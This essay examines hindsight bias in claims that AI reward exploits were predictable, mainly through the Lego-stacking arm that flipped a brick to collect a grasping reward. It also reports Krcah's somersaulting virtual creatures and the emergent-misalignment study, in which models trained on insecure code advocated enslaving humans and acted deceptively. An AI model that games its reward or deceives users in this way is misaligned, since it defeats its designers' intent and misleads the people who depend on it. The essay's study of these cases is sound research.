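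The flip is surprising at first, but little of the surprise remains once the reader rereads the rule and notices the words "bottom face", so the model predicts a strong bias. Readers would have been slower to call the behavior obvious if the team had reported only that the arm kept collecting the grasping reward without grasping anything, and that nobody could work out how. The exploits that people discuss most are probably ones that somebody has managed to explain, so readers' impressions of predictability are least trustworthy for those exploits.

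A specialist who has read about dozens of exploits may not find the flip surprising. According to the model, she should then show little hindsight bias. But her statement that she expected it can still be misleading if she expected some kind of exploit, not specifically an upside-down brick.

The effect of surprise also seems to depend on which component of hindsight bias researchers measure. Nestler and Egloff reached this conclusion in 2009, after Blank and colleagues had separated the components in studies of political elections. Earlier studies could have disagreed because some measured whether people thought an outcome had to happen and others measured whether people thought it could have been known in advance.

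People looking back can see an outcome as both inevitable and unforeseeable. Blank, Musch and Pohl cite a study by Blank and Nestler that found this combination in people's views of Leipzig's candidacy for the Olympic Games. Surprise can produce both impressions without any faulty reasoning. People can use their surprise as a clue to how far their prediction would have been from the outcome. Surprise can also lead them to look for an explanation, and a good explanation makes the outcome seem necessary.

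An engineer who is astonished to hear that the robot flipped the brick might then read the reward rule and say that any agent trained on it would have done the same. She might also remember her astonishment and say that nobody could have seen the flip coming. She bases her claim about the robot on the explanation and her claim about the designers on her own reaction.

Both statements could be wrong. The explanation covers only one agent, and her surprise came from hearing an anecdote. Someone who had spent an afternoon looking for ways to cheat the reward function might have found the flip, so surprise is weak evidence that an exploit was unforeseeable.

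The other reason people call a failure unforeseeable is to protect themselves, but Pezzo's experiments suggest that they may do this only when they feel responsible for the failure. If so, self-protection would not explain why a stranger who reads about the robot says that nobody could have foreseen the flip.

### Hindsight bias in written accounts

Most people who judge an AI exploit know it only from an account written by someone who already knew the outcome. Researchers at the German institute IWM Tübingen examined how this affects Wikipedia by comparing versions of articles from before and after an event. In work published in 2018, which covered a broad variety of events, they found no trace of hindsight bias in most of the articles but robust evidence of it in articles about disasters.

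In a study of readers, people who had not known about an event showed hindsight bias after reading a biased article about it. Those who knew about the event had already developed the bias, and the article strengthened it.

A later study from the same group compared Wikipedia with individuals. The researchers questioned people before and after a state election, and asked others to rate how far the matching versions of the Wikipedia article suggested a particular outcome or presented it as foreseeable and inevitable. The individuals showed hindsight bias. For the article, the statistical analysis did more than fail to find bias; it gave substantial support to the conclusion that there was none.

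The group's study of the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan is the closest to an account of AI gaming, because all the participants already knew what had happened. German and Vietnamese participants read the Wikipedia article on the power plant, in a version from either before the disaster or eight weeks after it began. Only the later version described conditions that had led to the accident. Its readers considered the disaster more inevitable and more foreseeable than readers of the earlier one did, and cultural background made no significant difference.

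This fits causal model theory, though it is not a clean test. The later article described the disaster as well as its causes, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference. The questions about inevitability were also a rough measure. Their consistency, where 1 means that answers to related questions agree perfectly, was 0.60 among the Germans and only 0.31 among the Vietnamese.

Pezzo's model suggests one reason articles about disasters might differ from other articles. Disasters usually shock people and leave them wanting an explanation, and investigators then publish causes that an editor can cite. In *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work?*, Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2023) used one field study and three experiments in the context of Wikipedia to investigate how the bias gets into writing. Their earlier paper, *Debiasing media articles*, is about reducing the bias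 while people write.

Reports of AI exploits resemble articles about disasters in ways that probably matter here. They describe a failure that surprised somebody, and they generally exist because somebody found the cause. But they lack safeguards that may help keep Wikipedia fair. Wikipedia's guidelines require verifiable information from reliable sources, whereas someone writing a blog post or giving a talk can tell the story in whatever way makes it clearest. Wikipedia's article on the Fukushima plant also existed before the disaster, so readers can look up what people thought was worth writing about the plant at the time. For most exploits, nobody publicly described the reward function until it had gone wrong.

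An incorrect explanation can also have this effect. Another paper from IWM Tübingen found that conjectures are enough to cause hindsight bias. The slightly wrong version of the reward rule in DeepMind's blog post explains the flip as well as the real rule does, so readers had no reason to find the flip less obvious.

### Rewriting a gaming account

A reader cannot forget the flip, but Roese and Vohs conclude that considering alternative causal explanations can reduce hindsight bias. Trying to think of too many alternatives can have the opposite effect. *When debiasing backfires* reports two studies in which people listed either two or ten thoughts about how an event might have turned out differently. Those who listed two found it easy and showed no significant hindsight bias. Listing ten was hard and increased the bias, presumably because people took the difficulty as a sign that there were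 few other ways for the event to turn out.

These results suggest a way to read an account of gaming, although they come from other kinds of events and do not show how well it would work for AI systems. The reader starts by removing the exploit, along with any words that only someone who knew about it would use, such as "flawed", "loophole" or "wrong reference point". She then puts back the rest of the reward rule. For the Lego robot, the result might look like this:

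A simulated arm with six joints and three fingers has 7.5 seconds to pick up a red brick and stack it on a blue one. At the start of training it moves mostly at random. It earns a small reward for reaching the red brick, a larger one for having the brick's bottom face more than 3 centimeters above the table, and the largest for a finished stack. The designers want the arm to grip the red brick and move it toward the top of the blue one.

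The reward sizes follow the published version of the project, and the earlier version that led to the flip may have differed. Even so, a reader could find several possible problems in the passage. For instance, an arm might hover beside the brick to keep collecting the reward for reaching it, a problem that doesn't involve the bottom face.

This version is suitable for asking whether somebody could have thought of the exploit, because it doesn't contain the idea. Judging how likely the exploit was, once somebody had thought of it, requires a list. The reader can put the flip next to two or three other possible results of training, without marking which of them occurred:

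- The arm grips the red brick, lifts it and never puts it down.
- The arm turns the red brick over on the table.
- The arm knocks the red brick into the air.
- The arm stacks the bricks as intended.
- The arm does something else.

She then divides 100 percent among them. The flip now shares that total with success and with other failures, including the arm that never lets go, which the Lego team also encountered. Given the fault-tree experiments, she should probably assign "something else" a higher probability than feels natural. She shouldn't treat her difficulty in imagining more alternatives as evidence about the robot.

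Finally, whether the designers could have predicted the loophole depends on what they could observe, and when. Before training, they had the text of the rule, an untrained arm to watch, a simulator in which to test the reward, and the published boat-racing case. After a training run, they could also have watched a recording or compared how often the arm collected the grasping reward with how often it stacked the bricks. A large gap between the two rates would have revealed a problem even to someone who had never thought of an upside-down brick. The team's paper mentions the episode too briefly to show which of these checks they made.

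It may be fair to say that designers who had a recording of the flip and did not watch it should have noticed the behavior. People often confuse this criticism with the claim that the designers should have expected the flip before any recording existed, which nothing in the recording supports.

The rewritten account can still give the exploit away, because its writer knew the answer. Fischhoff's students gave different weight to the details of a passage once they knew the outcome, even when he told them to ignore it, and a writer choosing which details to keep faces the same problem. One test is whether each detail would have appeared in a description of a reward that worked. The 3-centimeter threshold passes, since anyone describing the rule would need it. "Bottom face" is more doubtful. A technical description would say where on the brick the simulator measures height, but also how it measures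 reaching and stacking. The passage about the Lego robot gives a measuring point only for the grasping reward, so an attentive reader could guess that the flaw is there. Correcting this would take the original reward code, or at least a description written before the arm turned the brick over.

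## Stating a claim of predictability so that it can be checked

"Anyone could have seen that coming" is hard to test because it doesn't specify who "anyone" is, what "that" refers to or how confident they would have been. A critic who says it about the Lego robot can keep changing her meaning. If nobody on the team expected an upside-down brick, she can say she meant cheating in general, and if most robotics researchers would not have expected cheating either, she can say a careful one would have.

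A predictability claim that somebody can check has five parts:

- the behavior, described clearly enough that a stranger could watch a recording and say whether it happened
- the people who could have expected it, such as the designers or other researchers who had trained simulated arms
- the date, which can be an event such as the start of the first training run with the faulty rule
- the information those people had by then
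- the probability they gave the behavior, or would have given it

A claim that a behavior was predictable should specify what information the designer had, because a designer who has only read the reward rule knows less than one who can also try it out in the simulator. It should also specify a probability, because otherwise it would be true of any cautious person who gives every imaginable failure a 1 percent chance.

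The remark about the Lego robot could mean any of these claims, among others:

1. Before the first training run with the bottom-face rule, a member of the team who had read the rule wrote down that the arm might turn the brick over, and gave this at least a 5 percent chance.
2. At that time, most researchers who had trained simulated arms would have given the flip at least a 20 percent chance if somebody had shown them the full rule and asked about an upside-down brick.
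3. At that time, two engineers with the reward code and the simulator, but no trained agent, would have had at least an even chance of finding some way to collect the grasping reward without a grasp in one afternoon.

Each claim could be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence. We can't tell from the flip alone whether any of them is true, because events that people rightly consider unlikely still happen sometimes. This is why people use scoring rules to grade forecasters on many predictions instead of one.

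### Four questions about predictability

One dated note is enough to show that someone predicted an exploit, but it is little evidence of what other people could have expected. If 50 researchers each list ten possible failures, a few of the 500 guesses will probably come true, and people will remember those. A lack of notes is only weak evidence that nobody thought of the exploit, because engineers seldom write down worries they consider far-fetched.

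The claim that a competent person would have given the exploit a substantial probability is different, because it concerns people who may never have considered the matter. "Substantial" needs a number, and "competent" can mean either typical or careful. American law uses the careful version. Rane (2024) explains in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that the "reasonable person" whom courts use as a yardstick is not the average person, who may occasionally text while driving. A survey of typical reward designers would therefore not settle a claim about careful ones. Someone who makes a claim about careful designers has to say what the care consists of without using knowledge of the outcome. They can describe "a designer who tests each reward term separately", but not "a designer who checks for upside-down bricks", because that check is drawn from the exploit itself.

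A reasonable search can find an exploit that nobody expects. In the Lego case, a script could have dropped the red brick onto the table a thousand times at random, with the arm out of reach, and listed every resting position that earned the grasping reward. Any position on the list would have revealed the loophole, because the arm could not have been holding the brick. The team could have found the loophole this way even if every member had thought the flip less than 1 percent likely.

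However, this script is suspiciously well suited to the flip. It would have missed the other agent, which held on to its brick and never stacked it. The team could have run dozens of checks before training and had no particular reason to choose this one. A fair way to judge whether a reasonable search would have worked is to set a time limit, such as an afternoon for two engineers, and let people who don't know the outcome choose which checks to run.

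Precautions can be worthwhile even when an exploit is improbable. Suppose a one-hour check always catches a particular class of faults, and each such fault would otherwise waste 40 hours of work. The check is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent. If the arm is real and the damage would be equivalent to losing 2,000 hours of work, the threshold falls to 0.05 percent. If the check catches only half of the faults, both thresholds double. The relevant probability covers every fault that the check might catch, so it can be much higher than the probability of the flip alone.

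Courts face a similar question in negligence cases. According to Rane, they consider whether a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have taken a precaution the defendant neglected. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837, a man built a haystack at the edge of his property. His neighbor repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, and he answered that he would chance it. He did not need to foresee the danger himself, because his neighbor had already described it to him.

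Three claims can therefore all be true: nobody predicted the Lego robot's flip, most competent designers would have thought it unlikely, and the team should still have run an easy test that would have exposed it.

### Choosing the description before judging the claim

The same event fits many descriptions, and the broader ones are easier to predict. The probabilities in this table are invented, but any consistent set would rise in the same order because each description includes every case in the one above it.

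| Description of the behavior | Illustrative probability before training |
|---|---|
| The arm turns the red brick over on the table | 3% |
| The arm collects the grasping reward without grasping | 15% |
| The arm collects reward without stacking the bricks | 50% |
| Training goes wrong in some way | 90% |

A researcher who held these views could truthfully say both that she expected trouble and that she never expected the flip. Once she knows about the flip, she may remember her 90 percent and feel that it covered this outcome. Designers who want to avoid blame have the opposite temptation, to describe the behavior in so much detail, down to which finger pushed the brick, that nobody could have predicted it.

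People who disagree about whether a behavior was predictable should agree on a description of it before they look at anyone's predictions. The description should be specific enough that a designer could have acted on it. A designer who was told that "the arm collects the grasping reward without grasping" would have known which part of the reward rule to test, but "training goes wrong" is too vague to act on.

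Courts face this problem when they decide whether a defendant should have foreseen an accident. A well-known example is *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels*, which lawyers call the flaming-rat case. William Daniels, a machinist in Mississippi who was legally a minor, was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in an 8-by-10-foot room. The room had a gas heater with a pilot light, a detail given in Abnormal Use's *The Flaming Rat Case*. According to Fletcher Law Office's *Rat on Fire*, the family's lawyers argued at trial that gasoline dripped onto a rat inside the machine, and that the rat ran toward the heater's flame and set off the explosion that killed Daniels.

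The employer argued on appeal that it could not have foreseen a gasoline-soaked rat. In 1949 the Supreme Court of Mississippi rejected the argument. It held that the negligence lay in having gasoline close to an open flame, and that what ignited it was "incidental except as illustrating the range of foreseeability". In an earlier case the court cited, the igniting agent had been lightning. The employer's witnesses had also testified that they repeatedly told workers not to use gasoline. There was no evidence that anybody had warned Daniels himself, so the court thought this testimony mainly showed that the employer expected workers to use gasoline.

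The court separated a foreseeable kind of harm from the unforeseeable manner in which it occurred. In the Lego case, the kind of harm might be an agent collecting a shaping reward without performing the step it was meant to encourage, and the manner would be flipping the brick upside down. A critic could argue that the team should have guarded against that kind of failure, particularly since the boat-racing example was already public. But the Mississippi court found the employer liable whether or not anyone could have predicted the rat. The comparison therefore supports a claim about precautions, but not a claim that the designers should have expected the flip.

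Even after separating the kind from the manner, somebody must decide how broad the kind is. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 House of Lords decision available on BAILII, one judge wrote that a careless party is liable even for much greater damage than it could have foreseen, and escapes only if the damage differs "in kind". The outcome of another English case, summarized in e-lawresources' *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company*, depended on that distinction. Somebody accidentally knocked an asbestos lid into a cauldron of molten liquid, which exploded moments later and burned a man standing nearby. His claim failed because the company could have foreseen a splash but not an explosion.

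If the court had described the foreseeable harm as burns from hot liquid after a lid falls in, the man might have won. It also counted against him that nobody knew at the time that asbestos could react that way. In the Daniels case, by contrast, everyone knew that gasoline near a flame was dangerous. A team that trains an agent with an untested reward may be in either position, depending on whether anyone has published a similar failure.

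### A prediction made "as a reference class"

An online discussion of a more recent AI result contains a claim whose truth depends on how one describes the behavior. Betley, Tan and colleagues, in a summary quoted by Willison (2025), report that they trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in response to requests unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehavior that follows from narrow training. It is not specification gaming in the strict sense, because a typical reward for helpful and harmless answers would give such behavior a low score.

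The discussion began on the forum LessWrong, where *genericmodel's shortform* discussed a different prediction, about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The user argued that RLHF's apparent success should not make people much more optimistic, since it had been "totally predictable 3 years ago". Another participant agreed that it had been obvious RLHF would seem to work for quite a long time, but asked how long that was. Without a date or a level of capability at which the method should fail, almost any observation up to now would fit the prediction.

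Later in the thread, one participant called emergent misalignment a new kind of failure. A second disagreed, writing that it seemed "exactly the kind of thing" they would have predicted five years earlier "as a reference class". A reference class is a group of cases treated as similar when making predictions. Here, the cases were ones in which training generalizes in strange ways and fails to produce what the developers want. The second participant gave examples of what a model might have ended up caring about, including its own reward signal, an odd moral principle, or predicting the next word.

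If the claim is true, the participant was almost certain that some form of unwanted generalization would occur. That would have been a good reason to test a model on many unrelated tasks after any narrow training, and someone who did so would have had a fair chance of discovering emergent misalignment. The result should then have changed the participant's general view very little.

The claim would not show that the participant, or anyone else, would have expected a model trained on bad code to talk about enslaving humans. The first participant pointed out in reply that the models had behaved like cartoon villains, whereas people had worried about AI systems misaligned in complex and alien ways. The participant's own examples are closer to the alien kind. The claim also offers little support for any particular theory of how training goes wrong, because this result would count as a success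 for nearly every theory that predicts trouble.

To make the comment checkable, the participant would have to specify the experiment and give a probability. For example, they might say that if someone had described the insecure-code training to them five years earlier, they would have given at least a 30 percent chance that the model would also give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved normally would then count against the prediction. This claim still depends on what the participant now believes they would have said, so a survey of people who had not seen the result would be better evidence of what researchers expected.

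In context, the comment is more modest than it sounds on its own. The participant went on to argue that researchers should not concentrate on fixing this one form of misbehavior, because the main lesson was how little they can predict or control what a system will learn. The participant was not claiming that the specific result was easy to foresee, so quoting only the words "I would have predicted" would nearly reverse their position.

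Other commenters in the thread acknowledge that old opinions are hard to reconstruct. One, evidently genericmodel, admits that it is hard to say in retrospect what probability they would have given, because they had not preregistered their guesses. Another writes that it is hard for people not to feel that their current view is the one they "did have all along" when they have forgotten the views that later evidence discredited.

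### Learning from an outcome

Someone who raises their estimate of an exploit's probability after seeing it may simply be learning. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) illustrates this with an urn that contains an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Someone draws balls one at a time, putting each back before drawing the next. The first four are two red and two blue, so the chance that the fifth will be blue is 50 percent. If the fifth is blue, it is reasonable to conclude that blue had a better than even chance on that draw, because the ball is evidence that the urn contains more blue than the first four draws suggested. If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the estimate rises to 4/7, or about 57 percent.

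A similar calculation works for an exploit. Suppose a designer assumes that every training run with a certain rule has the same unknown chance of producing the exploit. She can describe her uncertainty about that chance with a Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. Her estimate for the next run is *a*/(*a* + *b*). She adds 1 to *a* after each run that produces the exploit and 1 to *b* after each run that doesn't.

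If she starts with Beta(1, 9), her estimate is 1/10, or 10 percent. If she then trains one agent and it uses the exploit, her distribution becomes Beta(2, 9), and her estimate for the next run rises to 2/11, or about 18 percent.

She can correctly say that another agent trained on this rule has an 18 percent chance of using the exploit and that, judging by what she knows now, the first agent had about the same chance. But if she says she would have given it 18 percent before training, she is wrong by 8 percentage points, because the extra 8 points come from a result that nobody had yet. She would be equally wrong to say that her colleagues should have given it 18 percent, if they had the same information she had then.

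We can't tell from the size of the increase whether somebody is learning or showing hindsight bias. In this example the odds double from 1:9 to 2:9, which is about the average increase in Fischhoff's first experiment. Only his second experiment, in which students tried to ignore the outcome, showed an error. Fischhoff and Beyth make the same point about real events. Usually there is no model like the urn for calculating how far an estimate ought to rise. It is much easier to show that people are wrong about what they would have said if they had not known the outcome.

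How much she should learn also depends on how firmly she held her original estimate. All three designers in this table start at 10 percent and see the exploit in a single run.

| Starting distribution | Estimate before the run | Estimate after the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 0.9), very unsure | 10% | 55% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 18% |
| Beta(10, 90), fairly sure | 10% | 11% |

A designer who now considers an exploit more likely than not may therefore have started with an estimate of 10 percent and revised it soundly. Her present estimate, even if it is reasonable, cannot show what she believed before.

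Fischhoff and Beyth argue in a footnote that an old estimate still matters after someone has a better one. People usually have to be at least partly aware of what they are learning, they say, and estimates made after the event are generally flawed anyway. They also describe how a false memory could mislead someone. A person gives an event a 30 percent chance, is caught unprepared when it happens, and later remembers having said 50 percent. The person then resolves to be ready for anything they consider 50 percent likely, which leaves them unprepared for the next event to which they give 30 percent. If they had remembered the real figure, they might have learned that their information was poor and that they should expect many more surprises.

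More recent experiments suggest that useful learning can itself produce the false memory. Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur published two in 2023, and *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation* (Kreis, 2025) describes them in detail. In the first, people estimated the populations of various countries, saw the true figures, and then tried to recall their original estimates. Their recollections had moved toward the true figures. But they had also learned something about the populations of countries in general, so they made better estimates than before for countries they had not yet considered.

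The second experiment tested whether the learning caused the bias. Some participants saw the true populations only of countries they had not estimated. They still remembered their original estimates as more accurate than they had been, and gave better estimates for new countries. Others saw the correct figures for the original countries, but labeled as something unrelated, such as film budgets. These participants showed neither effect. If people were just drawn toward any number they had recently seen, the mislabeled figures should have distorted their memories too.

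*Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) repeated the second experiment with a more familiar subject, the sugar content of food. The researchers randomly assigned 340 participants to four groups, and all participants estimated the sugar in 32 foods. One group then saw the correct values, another saw values for different foods, a third saw the correct values labeled as the longitudes of European cities, and a fourth read an unrelated text. The first two groups showed hindsight bias and made better estimates for new foods. The other two groups showed neither effect.

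Learning does not seem to fully explain how people recall their estimates. In both studies, the hindsight bias was smaller than the improvement on new items. If people had made a fresh estimate with their new knowledge and reported it as their old one, the bias should have been at least as large as the improvement. Kreis suggests they may also have considered how accurate their original estimates were likely to have been, which would pull their recollections back toward those estimates.

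The participants in these experiments estimated quantities, not the chance that an agent would use an exploit, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to AI designers. If they do, reading about the Lego robot could make a designer better at judging other reward functions but also make her remember her earlier judgments as better than they were. The results from the groups that saw facts only about other countries or foods suggest that an engineer who reads about exploits in other systems might misremember her forecast for her own system before she learns how it behaved.

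## Checking the claim against records made beforehand

An engineer who says she predicted an exploit may be right, but her memory isn't enough to show it. Roese and Vohs attribute hindsight bias partly to selective recall, in which people more readily remember information that fits what they now know to be true. If she had a dozen worries before a training run, she will most easily remember the one that came true. A note dated before the run stays the same whatever the agent does, but someone searching for notes afterwards can still select the ones that look accurate.

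### Predictions about Nixon's trips

Fischhoff and Beyth tested such memories with real forecasts. President Nixon visited China in February 1972 and the Soviet Union in May. Before the trips, students at two Israeli universities estimated the probability of each of 15 possible outcomes of a visit. The outcomes included a meeting between Nixon and Mao, a joint space program with the Soviet Union, and the arrest of Soviet Jews who tried to speak to Nixon. Nobody told the students they would later have to remember their answers.

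After the trips, the researchers asked the students to fill in the same questionnaire again with the probabilities they had originally given. Students who couldn't remember a figure were to give the one they would have given just before the trip. The students then marked which outcomes they believed had happened. The researchers relied on these beliefs because students often disagreed with one another, and with press reports, about what Nixon had done.

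Of the 116 students who answered both times, about three quarters remembered too high a probability more often than too low a one for outcomes they believed had happened. For outcomes they believed had not happened, 57 percent remembered too low a probability more often than too high a one, which is close enough to half that it could be chance.

The bias seemed to become more common with time. For outcomes they believed had happened, 67 percent of students showed the bias after two weeks and 84 percent after several months, though this difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance. A text from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence repeats the 84 percent figure. That figure is a share of people, so it doesn't measure how much their memories had changed.

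For that, Fischhoff and Beyth plotted the typical remembered probability against the original one and fitted a line for each kind of outcome. The lines give these values:

| Probability given before the trip | Remembered, if the student believed it happened | Remembered, if the student believed it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 13% |
| 30% | 65% | 26% |
| 60% | 76% | 45% |
| 90% | 87% | 64% |

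The study is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size, so the 58 percent in the top row is a poor guide to what an engineer would remember about an unlikely exploit. Few outcomes that students considered unlikely took place, so the line is based on little data at that end. Ordinary forgetting could also explain part of the rise. A student who gave the meeting with Mao a 10 percent chance and later forgot that figure might guess one closer to what most people had thought.

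Fischhoff and Beyth also counted how often outcomes that the students had rated unlikely came true. The students believed that 10 percent of the outcomes they had called impossible had happened, as had 16 percent of those they had given a 5 percent chance. But when the researchers used the probabilities the students remembered giving, hardly any outcome rated below 30 percent had happened. The students had been surprised fairly often but had mostly forgotten it.

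Making a prediction didn't seem to protect the students' memories. Another 64 students, who had made no predictions, estimated after the trips what they would have predicted, and their answers leaned in the same direction about as often. Writing down a probability therefore helps only if somebody later reads it.

Experts make this mistake too. In his *New Yorker* article *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand reports that the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts routinely misremembered the probabilities they had assigned to events.

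### Ranking the evidence

Evidence that somebody foresaw an exploit comes in several forms, which the table lists from strongest to weakest. The quotations are invented.

| Evidence | Example for the Lego robot | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A dated probability | "5 percent chance that the arm turns the brick over to get the grasping reward" | Somebody had the idea and took it this seriously |
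| A dated description | "The arm could just turn the brick over" | Somebody had the idea |
| A dated general warning | "Shaping rewards often backfire" | People had a reason to look for trouble |
| A later recollection | "I remember thinking of that" | Very little, unless it leads to a record |

Each record has to predate the training run that revealed the exploit, because a note written between that run and the paper's publication may already reflect the outcome.

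A note that gives a probability ranks above one that only describes the behavior, because people mention many possibilities that they don't expect. This ranking assumes that both notes describe the same behavior. A low probability can count against the claim that the behavior was predictable. If a designer wrote that the flip had a 1 percent chance, she deserves credit for imagining it, but her note is evidence that an informed person thought it very unlikely.

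General warnings are easy to find and to overrate. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards that were not potential-based. To make a potential-based reward, designers score every situation by how promising it looks. The agent gains reward when the score rises and loses it when the score falls. An agent that goes in a circle returns to its starting score, so it gains no reward overall, leaving aside adjustments for delay. If the agent can instead collect a fixed reward repeatedly, it can gain reward by going in circles.

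Popov and colleagues described the Lego robot 18 years after this warning. Like the boat-racing case, the warning gave designers a reason to distrust shaping rewards, but nothing in it suggested that a robot would turn a brick upside down. It may not describe what went wrong, either. Rewards that are not potential-based are dangerous because they can change which behavior earns the most. In the published Lego experiments, the agent collected reward at each of 150 steps. At 0.25 per step, an arm that held the grasping reward for the whole attempt would earn 37.5, while agents that reliably stacked the bricks earned more than 100. If the faulty version used similar amounts, stacking still earned the most, and flipping the brick was just easier to discover.

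A recollection proves little, but it is worth following up. Someone who remembers raising the problem may also remember the meeting or message where they raised it, and the message might still exist.

### Where to look

Design notes and review threads are the most likely places to find written concerns. A proposal for a new reward may contain a section on risks, and a colleague reviewing the code may have asked what would happen if the brick landed on its side. The code's history can also show foresight that nobody wrote down. If a designer added a test before the first training run that rejects an inverted brick, she had thought of inverted bricks. People can rewrite the dates in a code history, so the time at which a shared server received the change is more trustworthy than the time on the author's computer.

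Comparing the Lego robot's code before and after the correction would also show what the faulty reward rule was and which point on the brick the corrected rule measures. The public record leaves both unclear. Popov and colleagues don't give the faulty rule in their paper. In the appendix, they locate the red brick by a point roughly at its center, but for the grasping reward they use only the "height of brick 1 above table".

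Earlier papers can show what designers could have learned from other people's failures. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues, includes one such precedent. In digital evolution, a program makes varied copies of candidate designs and keeps those that score well on a fitness function, which serves a similar purpose to a reward. A researcher named Krcah used it to breed virtual creatures that could jump. Krcah first scored the height of a creature's center of gravity, and some creatures grew into tall towers that stood still. Krcah then scored how far the creature's lowest block rose from the ground, and some creatures evolved a long pole with a heavy head. They toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air without a jump.

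Like the Lego arm, these creatures earned their score by lifting the part that had started at the bottom, which they did by turning upside down. Krcah published the work on evolving creatures in 2008, nine years before the Lego paper, but the collection containing this anecdote appeared 11 months after the Lego paper. Lehman and colleagues write that such stories rarely fit into scientific papers and that researchers mostly pass them on by word of mouth. A critic would have to check whether the 2008 paper described the somersault before using it as evidence against the Lego team.

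She would also have to allow for having found the match by working backward from the flip. A robotics researcher who heard the story in 2016 might also have heard others about sorting programs, lens design and aircraft landings, with no sign of which one would matter for a plastic brick.

### Searching without keeping only the hits

A search of the Lego team's messages for "flip" or "upside down" could find a correct prediction, but it would miss every worry about something else. A fairer search works like this:

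1. Choose the records and the period, such as all design notes and review threads before the first run with the bottom-face rule.
2. Search for broad terms that don't give away the exploit, such as "reward", "grasp" and "cheat", or read everything if there is little enough.
3. List every worry about the agent's behavior, with its date, its author and any probability.
4. Ask someone who doesn't know the outcome to decide which entries describe the same behavior.
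5. Only then mark which worries came true.

The finished list should include a separate category for warnings that nobody could test. If the team changed the reward in response to a warning, the change may have prevented the behavior, so it would be unfair to count that warning as a false alarm.

An empty folder is weak evidence that nobody foresaw the flip, because engineers have many worries they never write down. A long thread in which reviewers discuss a dozen ways to cheat the reward but never mention the flip is better evidence that it didn't occur to them.

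### Warnings that did not come true

In *Hindsight bias*, a 2007 LessWrong post, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, he expected that somebody would turn up minor intelligence warnings and that the hindsight would then begin. He was sure there had been minor warnings of an al-Qaeda plot, but supposed there had also been minor warnings of mafia activity and of nuclear material for sale.

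Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a seal called an O-ring lost its flexibility in the cold. There had been warning signs about the O-rings, but he argues that preventing the disaster would have required attention to every warning sign that seemed equally severe at the time, which would have been much more expensive than fixing the O-rings.

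Readers of Yudkowsky's post raised two good objections. One wrote that a criticism isn't wrong just because hindsight bias could explain it, and that better organization might have prevented some mistakes. Another cited apparent evidence that the officials responsible for preventing terrorism had actively worried about something very like the attack, and that their superiors had ignored them. Yudkowsky replied by asking what 50 other things those officials were actively worried about.

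His question is the right one, but it doesn't refute the objection until somebody answers it. The officials' superiors had good reason to act if this was one of three urgent worries, but the warning is much weaker evidence of a culpable mistake if it was one of 50 that seemed equally urgent. Similarly, an engineer's message warning about an upside-down brick can't count against her team until somebody finds out how many other warnings the team received and how serious they looked.

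If researchers warn of enough unlikely exploits, at least one warning will probably prove correct. Suppose researchers in many separate projects name 200 distinct exploits, each with an independent 2 percent chance of occurring. The chance that none occurs is 0.98 to the 200th power, or about 1.8 percent, so the chance that at least one occurs is about 98 percent.

| Number of exploits named | Chance that at least one occurs | Average number that occur |
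|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 50 | 64% | 1 |
| 200 | 98% | 4 |

If 200 exploits each have a 2 percent chance of occurring, on average four people will be able to point to a dated note that came true, and at least one person almost certainly will. Anyone who had called one of those exploits likely beforehand would still have been wrong. A note that named an exploit in advance is therefore weak evidence that the exploit was predictable.

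How weak this evidence is depends on how often people name unlikely exploits. Suppose people named 90 percent of the exploits that had an even chance of occurring and 60 percent of those with a 2 percent chance. Learning that somebody named a particular exploit would then multiply the odds that it was one of the likely ones by only 1.5 (90 / 60). If people had named only 3 percent of the unlikely ones, the odds would rise by a factor of 30. A correct warning therefore deserves more attention when it comes from someone who seldom gives warnings than when it comes from someone who warns about everything.

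The result also depends on the exploits being independent. If all 200 relied on the same bug, so that either all of them occurred or none did, the chance of at least one would be 2 percent. The calculation also doesn't suit 200 tricks available to a single robot, because an agent that settles on one trick will usually not use the others.

Even if the check always worked, spending an hour on each of the 200 warnings would come to about 50 hours for every exploit prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage an exploit could do.

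### How collections of exploits choose their cases

Published collections of exploits are a limited guide to how often researchers foresee them across projects. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in a 2020 post that they had gathered around 60 examples by "aggregating existing lists and ongoing contributions from the AI community". An exploit got onto their list only if it was a clear hack, somebody noticed it, and somebody thought it worth passing on. The list excludes projects in which the agent behaved as intended.

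Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the false assumptions behind a faulty objective are probably "details that simply never occurred to the designer". This plausibly explains how loopholes arise, but they don't say they based it on asking the designers in those 60 cases what they had expected.

Lehman and colleagues set out to collect stories of surprise. They put out an open call to researchers in digital evolution and offered co-authorship to those whose stories they accepted. They received 90 submissions and published 32. Researchers had little reason to submit a story about an exploit they had expected, and Lehman and colleagues say that exploits relying on unknown bugs "almost by definition surprise".

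Lehman and colleagues conclude from the anecdotes that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception". They may well be right, and as experienced researchers they have more evidence than these anecdotes. But the anecdotes come from several decades of work, and nobody knows how many experiments they were drawn from. Surprise would be common if 32 surprises came from 100 experiments, but not if they came from 100,000. Lehman and colleagues propose a survey of how often researchers experience surprise, and they note that it would depend on researchers' own reports.

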